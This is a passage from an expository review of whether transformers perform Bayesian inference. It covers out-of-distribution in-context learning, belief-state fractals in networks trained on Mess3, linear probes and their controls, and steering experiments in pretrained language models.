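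Gradient descent on squared errors has trouble explaining a network's answers at the other extreme, when there are few training tasks. In the two-point example, its steps lead to 1.60 or 1.33, and it doesn't favour slopes 1 and 2 over any others. A network that answers 1.62 because it has memorised those two slopes must be using a different procedure.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

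Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the distribution out of training. Each task was a set of ten slopes, scaled so that all possible tasks lay on the surface of a sphere. They trained each transformer only on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed direction, then tested it on tasks from the whole sphere.

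When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on the part of the sphere they had trained on. Above 120 degrees they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks pointing in the opposite direction. With noisy data the switch came at about 135 degrees. A Bayesian whose prior matched the training distribution could not do this, because it would give tasks outside the training region zero probability. The earlier defence of ridge regression does not explain the result either, since the researchers never drew training tasks from the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would produce this behaviour.

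The result is less dramatic than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions the region within 120 degrees covers about 94 percent of the sphere. The result also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve a prior. If a network's predictions are proportional to the y values in its prompt, as they are in ridge regression and linear attention, then reversing the sign of every y value reverses the prediction. A network of this kind that handles a task correctly will therefore also handle the opposite task.

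Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for a single layer of linear attention in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. If the training tasks come from several subspaces (sets of tasks built by combining a few basic directions), the layer can also solve tasks at any angle between them, even though such tasks had zero probability in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* to measure the diversity of training tasks by how many separate directions they cover. In these cases the shape of the fitted function explains the generalisation better than a posterior does.

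Generalisation is much worse when the new task is a different kind of function. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families. In one mixture of linear functions of 20 inputs, half the functions used all the inputs and half used only two. The transformer predicted each kind about as well as a network trained on that kind alone. When a function used about four inputs, the transformer's predictions fell between those of the two specialised networks, as one might expect from a weighted average.

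Another transformer learned straight lines and sine waves. It continued either one well, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from the sum of a line and a wave and both contributed substantially. Transformers trained on sine waves also did badly on frequencies far from those common in training.

These failures count against the idea that the transformers had learned a general method of fitting curves, but they are not clear evidence against the Bayesian description. The examples contained no noise, so enough of them from the sum of a line and a wave would rule out every function in the training prior. Every hypothesis then has a likelihood of zero, and the posterior is undefined. A Bayesian who allowed for some noise would still have produced a compromise between the best line and the best wave.

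Other researchers have found that transformers can handle new combinations if training prepares them for it. Panwar and colleagues used functions built from 10 out of 55 possible terms, which allows about 29 billion selections. Transformers trained on 10 selections did badly on the others. Those trained on more selections, up to 5,000, learned to handle unseen ones but became less accurate on the familiar ones. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers trained on several families of functions separately struggled to learn combinations of them from examples in a prompt. A transformer that was also trained on one specific combination was much more flexible.

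## Belief states inside small transformers

Researchers train linear probes on a network's activations to test whether a network that makes Bayesian forecasts also contains a posterior. Hidden Markov models suit this test because an observer's belief state changes with every symbol and can be calculated exactly. In most of these experiments, researchers trained the networks only to predict the next symbol, using data that did not label the hidden states.

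### Updating a belief symbol by symbol

The most studied example is a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, each with a favoured symbol: A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3. At every step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's favoured symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

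An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the symbols starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is A, the belief becomes 0.85 for state 1 and 0.075 for each of the others. If the next symbol is B, the observer first allows for a possible move and then applies Bayes' rule.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
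| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the probability of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

For example, 0.773 is 0.85 × 0.90 for staying in state 1, plus 0.075 × 0.05 for arriving from each of the other two states.

We can write both steps as one formula. Let b be the belief, as a row of three probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting symbol x. The new belief is then

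b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾)

In the coin game, an observer only needed to count heads and tails. Here the order matters too, since B followed by A gives 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 instead.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal probabilities. Each of Mess3's three symbols moves the point according to its own fixed rule.

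The rule for A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted one near the corner for state 1. The rules for B and C do the same near the other corners. Any belief reachable after many symbols lies in one of these three smaller triangles, depending on the last symbol. Within that triangle, it lies in one of three still smaller triangles, depending on the symbol before that, and so on. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal, made up of three shrunken copies of itself.

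*Why Would Belief-States Have a Fractal Structure* (2024) compares this to a "chaos game". A player starts anywhere in a triangle, picks a corner at random, moves halfway towards it, and repeats. The points trace out the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal. The observer of Mess3 plays a similar game, in which each random symbol determines the next move.

Some hidden Markov models lead to simpler beliefs than Mess3 does. One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees a 1 gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next. If another 1 follows, the observer knows the exact position in the cycle from then on. An observer of Mess3 never becomes certain of the state. Even an endless run of As leaves the probability of state 1 at about 0.99, and new sequences keep producing new beliefs.

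### Finding the triangle in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 from up to ten symbols of context. They then ran every possible sequence through it and recorded the residual stream, which had 64 numbers at each position. For each input they also calculated the correct belief. Their probe was an ordinary linear regression,

b ≈ Wa + c

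where a is the recorded activity and W and c contain 195 constants. The same constants have to work for tens of thousands of inputs.

The probe's output closely reproduced the fractal. Its mean squared error in the last layer was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. The researchers made several checks:

- They repeated the analysis during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the probe's error fell as the network's forecasts improved.
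- They fitted the probe to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest, with similar errors.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its connection with the activity. The probe then mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so a linear probe can't draw the fractal out of unrelated activity.

When Shai and colleagues first posted the result online, one reader suspected that the fractal was largely an artefact of how they had drawn the data. They replied that they had applied only a single linear map to the activity to get the picture. That answers the objection, but the fractal adds less evidence than it appears to. *Why Would Belief-States Have a Fractal Structure* points out that any system that tracks these probabilities will produce it, so the fractal follows once we know that the activity encodes the beliefs linearly.

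For Mess3, even the encoding is only moderately surprising, because the forecast already determines the belief, as it does with two coins. If b₁ is the probability of state 1, the correct probability that the next symbol is A is

0.114 + 0.659 × b₁

and the same formula holds for the other states and their symbols. A network that forecasts well must therefore contain the belief in some form. It need not contain it in a linear form, because the last layer of a transformer produces scores that correspond to the logarithms of probabilities, whereas the belief is a linear function of the probabilities themselves. So the linear fit is a real finding about what training produces, but it hardly separates a network that tracks hidden states from one that simply forecasts symbols.

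### Equal forecasts with different beliefs

A second process avoids this problem, as adding a fair coin did in the coin game. It produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who knows where the groups begin can be in any of these situations, among others:

| Situation | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Possible next two bits |
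|---|---|---|
| A new group is about to start | 0.50 | 00, 01, 10 or 11 |
| The current group began with 0 | 0.50 | 00 or 11 |
| The current group began with 1 | 0.50 | 01 or 10 |

The correct forecast for the next bit is the same in all three situations, but the beliefs and the forecasts for later bits differ. If the network's activity contained only the next-bit forecast, no probe could distinguish them.

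An observer who starts without knowing the position in the group can hold 36 different beliefs about this process. Shai and colleagues found that they could recover these beliefs from the transformer's activity. The distances between pairs of beliefs in the probe's output closely matched the correct distances, with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 would be perfect). They matched the distances between the correct next-bit forecasts much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

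This is better evidence for the Bayesian description than any match between outputs, because training never directly rewarded the network for keeping the three situations apart. Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction that doesn't affect the next bit may affect the one after, so a network that discarded it for good would eventually make worse predictions.

There is a theorem to this effect for recurrent networks, which carry a single state from one symbol to the next. The argument is weaker for transformers, as the researchers acknowledge, because a transformer can look back at earlier bits. It could discard the distinction at one position and recompute it at the next.

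The probe worked only when the researchers joined the activity of all the layers into one list. It failed on every layer alone, including the last, which they had expected to lose the distinctions because it only has to produce the next forecast. No part of a transformer takes all the layers as input at once, so the probe may have combined information that the network itself never combines.

Joining four layers of 64 numbers also gives the probe at least 256 inputs, while there are only about 2,000 strings of up to ten bits, many of which the process cannot produce. Shai and colleagues describe a test on held-out inputs for Mess3 but not for this process, so some of the fit could come from the probe's flexibility. The comparison between 0.95 and 0.31 doesn't rule this out, because the researchers fitted the probe to the beliefs and not to the forecasts.

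Perfect forecasts do not require a linear encoding here either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task perfectly, although a linear probe cannot recover belief states from it.

### Which hidden states a network could represent

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same symbols with the same probabilities, so a posterior over hidden states seems to depend on which model the researcher chooses. Shai and colleagues answer that every process has a standard description, which treats two pasts as the same if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. They expect a network to represent the smallest set of hidden states that captures the differences in what could follow.

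Later work showed that the smallest description of a process need not consist of ordinary hidden states. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, reported on processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Some of these processes have a compact description that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics, or something more general, and networks trained on them represented that description. Points in this description play the same role as beliefs, but they aren't probabilities of mutually exclusive states.

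This affects what "belief" can mean here. One reader of the original post preferred to say that networks learn sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that keep everything relevant to the future. In the coin game, the number of heads and tails is a sufficient statistic. For Mess3 the summary is a posterior over three states, but for the quantum-like processes it predicts well without an underlying list of hypotheses. The curve-fitting description fits the quantum-like processes at least as well as the Bayesian one does.

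### How attention changes the update

In the updating rule, the effect of each symbol depends on the belief before it. Attention instead adds up one vector from each position, and each vector depends only on what is at that position. Piotrowski and colleagues asked what happens if we force belief updating into this form. They proposed that the first attention layer computes

starting belief + Σ (belief given one symbol alone − starting belief)

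where the sum runs over all the symbols so far, and each belief concerns the current hidden state. Each symbol makes its own correction, regardless of the others.

In the earlier example of A followed by B, seeing only the B would give probabilities of 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, and seeing only the A, one step earlier, would give 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. The table adds the two corrections to the starting belief and compares the result with the correct posterior. It also shows a noisier version of Mess3 that Piotrowski and colleagues used, in which the process stays in the same state with probability 0.70 and emits the favoured symbol with probability 0.60.

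| Version of Mess3 | Bayes' rule | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.51, 0.63, −0.14 |
| Noisier | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |

The shortcut is fairly accurate when each symbol carries little information, but when symbols are very informative it overshoots and can even produce a negative "probability".

Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers, in which an attention step is followed by an MLP that processes each position separately. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that looked like the one their formula predicts and was clearly different from the correct one. The MLP then stretched and compressed it into approximately the correct shape. The formula was most accurate when the favoured symbol had a probability between 0.20 and 0.60, and its accuracy fell gradually outside that range.

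The theory also predicts the attention weights. Without new evidence, an old observation becomes less informative by a factor of 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. In the noisier version this factor is 0.55, and the network's attention to earlier symbols fell by about that factor with each step back.

If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative. The process then tends to leave its current state, so an A makes state 1 more likely now but less likely one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one copy of the attention operation) should fail and two heads with opposite effects should succeed. The researchers found both results, but the vectors for symbols in the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

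These results reveal more about the network's method than the probe did. They also show that a fractal alone is not evidence of Bayes' rule. The separate corrections amount to a weighted sum of past symbols, with weights that shrink at each step back. Any such sum can produce a fractal, so only the fractal's particular shape can distinguish correct beliefs from such a sum. For example, when x = 1/6, the weights halve at every step and the formula gives exactly the Sierpinski triangle.

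In a one-layer transformer, the corrected belief appears only after the network's one attention step, so later positions can't read it. The network has to rebuild each belief from the symbols instead of using the posterior after one symbol as the prior for the next. Piotrowski and colleagues call this constrained Bayesian updating. A defender of curve fitting could call it a weighted sum followed by a learned correction, and both descriptions seem accurate. A deeper transformer could in principle pass beliefs from one position to another, but this experiment doesn't show whether any do.

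### Several hidden processes at once

Exact beliefs quickly become unwieldy when many things are hidden at once. Five processes with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief about all of them together takes 242 numbers (the last probability follows because they all add up to one). Five separate beliefs take only two numbers each, or ten in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran three copies of Mess3 alongside two of the quantum-like processes, which also need two numbers each. Each combination of the five outputs became a single token, giving 432 tokens. A token's number did not show the network that the token stood for five separate symbols.

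At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity. By the end it took 11, close to the ten predicted for separate beliefs about each process. A joint belief would have needed about 135. The five processes also occupied nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with up to 480 gave similar results, so lack of room can't explain why the beliefs were separate.

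This is still exact inference. If the processes are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so the ten numbers lose no information. The same is true when one process influences another, as long as the beliefs about them stay independent after the observer sees the tokens. The researchers found separate beliefs in that case too.

The researchers sometimes replaced the token with a random one to make separate beliefs inaccurate. In a small example of this effect, two hidden switches are each up or down with equal probability. A message reports both positions correctly half the time and is otherwise chosen at random from the four possible messages. The message received is "up, up".

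| Switches | Exact belief | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Only the first up | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Only the second up | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Both down | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Each switch is up with probability 0.75 in both columns, but separate beliefs leave out the connection between the two readings. If the first reading is wrong, the message was random, so the second is more likely to be wrong too.

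At every noise level, the transformers first settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number when noise replaced up to 5 percent of tokens. With more noise, they slowly added dimensions and their predictions improved. Even when half the tokens were random, the final activity looked more like separate beliefs than a joint belief.

Statisticians often make the same approximation on purpose, treating related quantities as independent to keep a calculation manageable. A supporter of the Bayesian description can therefore say that the network performs approximate inference. But Bayes' rule does not predict that the network will make this particular error, or that the error should shrink with further training. Predicting these requires knowing something about transformers and gradient descent.

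One plausible explanation that doesn't involve beliefs is that training first learns the parts that reduce the loss most, and later adds the smaller connections between them. Independent parts are easiest for a transformer to express because its last layer adds up scores for each token, and adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

The measurements don't fully establish what the networks had discarded. The dimension count covers only 95 percent of the variation, and the other 5 percent could contain some information about the connections. Also, as with Mess3, each separate belief corresponds to exactly one forecast for that process's next symbol, so the activity could equally represent a set of five forecasts.

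### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

All these processes are far simpler than language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to text that otherwise reads fairly normally. Jerpelea had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents while pushing its internal activity in one of eight directions, each associated with a different feature of language. The direction was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight, so it changed about once every 20 tokens.

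Jerpelea then trained a new transformer, with 110 million weights, on the finished text alone. An ideal observer, given how the ring worked and how each direction changed the writer's word probabilities, computed the correct posterior at every token. Jerpelea tested whether a linear probe could recover that posterior from the new transformer's activations.

Two other transformers served as controls. One learned from text with no hidden variable. The other learned from text with the same eight directions and the same rate of change, but each change was equally likely to lead to any of the other seven. The table shows how well the probes did on text with the ring. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.125.

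| Source | Fit to the correct posterior (R²) | Accuracy in naming the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Control without the ring | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 0.762 |

The transformer evidently learned the hidden variable, even though it lacked the observer's knowledge of how the text was generated. But most of the fit doesn't depend on the ring, because each direction affects the wording, and after enough tokens the wording alone identifies the state. Only the difference of 0.08 between the two transformers suggests knowledge of how states follow one another.

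Jerpelea also compared the two transformers on only the beginning of each document, before the state first changed. Knowing the ring does not help there, and the transformers did equally well, which supports this reading.

The control counts less against the Bayesian description than it might seem, because its training text also had persistent hidden states. It may therefore have tracked a posterior too, but with the wrong expectations about what follows a change. We could check this by calculating the beliefs of an observer who expects random jumps and testing whether they fit the control better than the correct beliefs do. As it stands, the experiment is good evidence about one part of the prior, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining fit comes from belief updating and how much from recognising the style of recent text.

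Jerpelea also found traces of the ring in how the transformer represents the states. Its average activity for each state, measured at the beginnings of documents, partly followed a circle. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true order fit best, but it did not stand out in either control. This result is about what the network learned about the variable in training, rather than its belief state for a particular text.

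### What a linear probe cannot show

A probe can reconstruct a belief from a record of the input, such as the counts of heads and tails in the coin game, even if the network never calculates that belief. Restricting the probe to a linear formula makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. For the noisier Mess3, a fading record of recent symbols already roughly corresponds to the correct beliefs, and a linear probe could use that record to reconstruct them.

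Controls can narrow down the possibilities. Fitting a probe to shuffled beliefs shows how well it can do when there is no connection to find, and testing it on held-out inputs shows whether it has only memorised its training data. An untrained network shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the architecture alone. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes this comparison in its tests. A network trained on a slightly different process, like Jerpelea's second control, shows how much of the accuracy depends on the structure in question. Another useful check would be to fit the same probe directly to simple summaries of the input, such as that fading record.

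None of these controls can show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had shown that beliefs were present but had not tested whether the network performs the updating. Jerpelea did no causal tests either.

Interventions can test whether the network uses the quantity that the probe found. In Mess3, after A and B, the correct belief in state 1 is 0.36 and the correct forecast for another A is 0.35. Researchers can alter the network's activity until the probe reads 0.85 for state 1 and 0.075 for each of the others. If the network uses that quantity, its forecast for A should rise to 0.67, with B and C at 0.16 each. Mess3 is well suited to this test because the correct forecast is known for every possible belief.

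*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examined the original Mess3 network in this way and found that probes with no penalty on large weights tend to find directions that fail such tests. One likely reason is that ordinary regression can put a large weight on a direction in which the activity barely varies, if that improves the fit even slightly, while the rest of the network ignores that direction. A probe can therefore fit almost perfectly using the wrong direction, and the network may still have a usable belief that a different probe would find. Researchers have also started to compare probes with interventions in pretrained language models, for instance in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief-like triangles in such a model without knowing the hidden states in advance.

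For Mess3, even a successful intervention on the last layer would show little, because changing the belief is equivalent to changing the forecast. A more revealing test would alter the belief at one position in a deeper transformer and examine the forecasts several symbols later. If the network carries its beliefs forward, those forecasts should change as Bayes' rule requires from the altered belief. They should not change at all if the network recomputes each belief from the symbols, as a one-layer transformer must.

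## Belief states inside pretrained language models

Researchers cannot calculate the correct beliefs for a pretrained language model as they can for Mess3, because the model learned from many kinds of text and nobody chose its prior. They can still control the model's input, look for a belief in the resulting activations, and then change those activations, which is called steering, to test whether the model uses that belief.

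### A language model reading random numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave lists of whole numbers to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution, for instance with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities include one for each possible next number in that range. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the true distribution.

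The model's forecast was a smooth bell curve, although a histogram of 100 numbers is ragged. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the model's prior favours normal distributions. But they also cite earlier work that describes such forecasts as kernel density estimation, an ordinary curve-fitting method that places a small bump on each observed number and adds the bumps together. This method also gives smooth forecasts.

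The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 and the spread from 20 to 200. Residual stream activity traced one smooth curve as the mean changed and another as the spread changed. The combinations form a curved surface on which each point corresponds to one mean and one spread. A linear probe distinguished nine means with 87 percent accuracy in the first layer and 99 percent in the last.

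A point on this surface gives only the model's best estimates, not a full posterior. After 1,000 numbers with a spread of 100, an observer should know the mean to within about 3, but the surface does not show this remaining uncertainty about the mean. One could look for it by comparing prompts of 100 and 1,000 numbers that lead to almost the same forecast. If an observer assumes a single fixed distribution, one surprising number should move the estimated mean about ten times as far after the shorter prompt.

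Sarfati and colleagues also tried to steer a forecast's mean from 300 towards 500. First they moved the last layer's activity halfway along a straight line towards the typical activity for 700. The mean rose as intended, but the spread grew well beyond 100. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

This is good evidence about the shape of the activity but weak evidence that the model uses a belief, because changing the last layer is almost the same as changing the forecast, as it is for Mess3. It is also unclear why the straight line failed. If the model did not rescale the last layer's activity before turning it into scores, the midpoint would average the logarithms of the two forecasts. For two exact bell curves with the same spread, this gives a bell curve midway between them with the same spread. The extra width probably comes from the rescaling, or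 from forecasts whose tails differ from a bell curve's.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast a few layers before the output of a larger Llama model. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activity for the seven possible answers formed a loop. Steering around the loop moved the probability from one day to the next in order, while steering straight across made it jump between days that are not neighbours. So the shape affects the model's answers, but in this task the loop orders the possible answers to a sum, and no evidence accumulates.

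### When the numbers change

The most revealing experiment with numbers is a switching test. Sarfati and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers from a distribution with a mean of 300, then switched without warning to a mean of 700, keeping the spread at 100. An observer who assumes one fixed distribution would simply average everything. After k new numbers, the forecast's mean would be about

(300 × 1,000 + 700 × k) / (1,000 + k)

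which is only 336 when k is 100. The model's forecast moved to 700 far sooner. It also became much wider after the switch, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is not an ideal Bayesian observer "under standard assumptions". The most important of these assumptions is that the distribution never changes. A fully Bayesian observer that allows for changes can abandon the evidence from 1,000 numbers after seeing two more. For example, an observer might know that the spread is 100 but think each number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a new distribution, whose mean could be anywhere from 0 to 999. If the first new number is 700, it is about 750 times as likely under a new distribution as under the old one, so the odds of a change rise from 1:999 to about 3:4. If the next number is also 700, the odds rise to about 1,600:1.

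A third possibility is that the models discount old evidence at a steady rate. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested this with a loaded die whose favoured face changed halfway through 100 rolls, and with a normal distribution whose mean jumped from 2 to −2. For versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, a Bayesian calculation that discounted old evidence fitted the models' forecasts better than one that weighted all evidence equally. They did not compare it with a calculation that allowed for sudden changes, so the result does not show that the discounting is steady.

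The table applies both calculations to the switch from 300 to 700. In the fading version, each number has 5 percent less weight than the one after it. I chose that rate for illustration and did not fit it to the model.

| New numbers | Perfect memory: mean | Perfect memory: spread | Fading memory: mean | Fading memory: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 304 | 108 | 461 | 220 |
| 20 | 308 | 114 | 557 | 216 |
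| 60 | 323 | 136 | 682 | 131 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 | 698 | 105 |

Fading memory reproduces the pattern Sarfati and colleagues saw, in which the mean settles before the spread. When the old numbers have only 5 percent of the total weight, they lower the mean by just 20 but widen the spread from 100 to 133.

The model narrowed its forecast slowly after the change, which is evidence that it did not restart cleanly. An observer who detected the change and started again, even with no prior knowledge of the new mean or spread, would have a forecast only about 5 percent too wide after 30 numbers. The model took about 300 tokens to narrow its forecast, which is 150 numbers if the count includes the commas.

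The switching test rules out one prior, not Bayes' rule in general. If the true mean drifts in small random steps, Bayes' rule discounts old evidence at a steady rate. *Sufficiency Theorem and Closed-Form Posterior for a Windowed Change Point Detection Task* (2026) makes the same point about changing environments, where an ideal observer gives evidence less weight as it ages. A suitable prior chosen after the test could fit almost any single response.

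### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary what a surprise means. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes an experiment by Nassar and colleagues in which surprising observations signalled a lasting change in some blocks and were isolated outliers in others. Participants learned more from a surprise in the first kind of block than in the second.

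Researchers could give a language model two prompts of this kind, one in which every earlier surprise began a lasting change and one in which every earlier surprise was a single stray number. Both prompts would end with the same 100 ordinary numbers around 300, followed by 700. The fading memory in the table gives the last number 5 percent of the weight in both prompts, so both forecasts would rise by about 20. A Bayesian who had learned how the sequence behaves would raise the forecast much more after the first prompt. The earlier part of each prompt sets the expected rate of change, so researchers couldn't adjust the prior after seeing the answer.

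A second test would measure how much accuracy a model loses by allowing for a change when none occurs. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on regression sequences in which the slopes changed once, at an unknown point. The transformers closely matched a Bayesian average over the possible change points. Before the change, they were less accurate than a transformer given the time of the change in advance, because their predictions already allowed for the possibility that the slopes had changed.

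Llama's forecasts for steady sequences should have the same drawback. With the fading memory in the table, the forecast's mean would keep fluctuating by about 16, because it effectively averages only 39 numbers. After 1,000 steady numbers, the forecast mean of the observer who expects one change in 1,000 should fluctuate by little more than 3.

Sarfati and colleagues found some evidence that the model's response depends on experience. They alternated between two distributions in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, and the forecast adjusted faster at later switches. A fixed rate of fading cannot explain this. A Bayesian who learned that the same two distributions keep returning would speed up, but so would a network that used attention to find earlier numbers near 700 and copied what followed them. The paper gives the second distribution's spread as 300 in the text and 100 in a caption, so the widths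 of these forecasts are hard to interpret.

### Searching for beliefs without known hidden states

Nobody knows in advance which hidden states to look for in ordinary text. Levinson searched for them in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as a sum of a few active features from a set of 16,384. Levinson grouped features that pointed in related directions and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. The search found 13 candidates. On a small transformer trained on five known hidden processes, the same method had recovered all five, though imperfectly.

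A triangle alone is weak evidence, because separate features could each cover one part of it without the model representing a mixture. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Of the five candidates that passed, one did so only for points near the corners, two only for points in the interior, and two for both.

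Levinson also tested three control groups made of randomly chosen features. According to the abstract, main text and conclusion, none passed the interior test, and the results table gives all three a p-value of 1.00 on it. The table's caption says that one control passed, but this is probably a mistake.

Even so, three controls are too few to show much. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five successes would fall among the 13 real candidates about 29 percent of the time. The comparison also favors the triangles, because a position combines information from several features and could beat any single feature without being a set of probabilities. Comparing it with two or three features together would be fairer.

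Levinson then steered the model towards individual corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. Levinson could not include four of the five candidates that had passed a predictive test, because their corners had no reliable descriptions. The fifth seems to concern grammatical person, with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text. It scored 0.419, the highest of any group. The best random control scored 0.358, higher than the scores of the other seven real candidates in the steering test.

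The grammatical-person candidate is therefore the only one supported by both prediction and intervention. But its second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unsteered text. In the interior of the triangle, where a belief should be uncertain and a mixture should matter most, its position predicted worse than the best single feature. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

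### Emotions as a story unfolds

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, started from concepts people already use. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and rescues them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell and recovered after the rescue.

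Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activity while it read the story with no question in the prompt. The typical error was 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.11 for a control set of arbitrary concepts, so probes do not work only for emotions. The emotions differed more clearly from the control concepts in how they were arranged. Pairs of emotions that were close together in the ratings were usually close together in the activity, and the arrangement resembled one from people's ratings of emotion words.

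The steering results also show why reading a quantity and changing it are different tests. When the researchers pushed the activity at a single layer in a probe's direction, later layers cancelled the change and the ratings hardly moved. Pushing at several layers worked, as did pushing at one layer along the difference between the average activity for two contrasting sets of stories. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the distances between emotions partly predicted these side effects (correlation 0.65).

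The experiment shows that the model keeps track of a story's emotional content and uses it when answering. Whether this is a belief in the Bayesian sense is much less clear. A sadness rating of 8 could mean that the story is very sad, not that anything has an 80 percent probability. Each reported rating is also an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, so certainty about a 5 and an even split between 0 and 10 would both count as 5, whereas a posterior would distinguish them. No one can calculate the correct posterior for how sad a story is, so the experiment cannot show whether each sentence moved the ratings by the right amount.

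### Steering as a change of prior

An earlier study makes quantitative predictions about steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were things it would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all answered as someone with a particular personality would answer, such as a narcissist. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from that personality. They proposed that steering shifts the prior, while the examples supply evidence:

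log odds on the personality = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's answers.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are −4 + √N, so the personality becomes the more likely explanation after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4 examples, while subtracting 2 raises it to 36. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change the number of examples needed.

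The formula predicts that the probability of answering in character follows an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows, and another as steering gets stronger. It also predicts that the two effects add together in the log odds, which determines where the model switches. The results fit all three predictions well. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, and the correlation for switching points was 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the correlation for Qwen's switching points was 0.91. A version of Llama with 70 billion weights needed far fewer examples, but the formula predicted its answers equally well.

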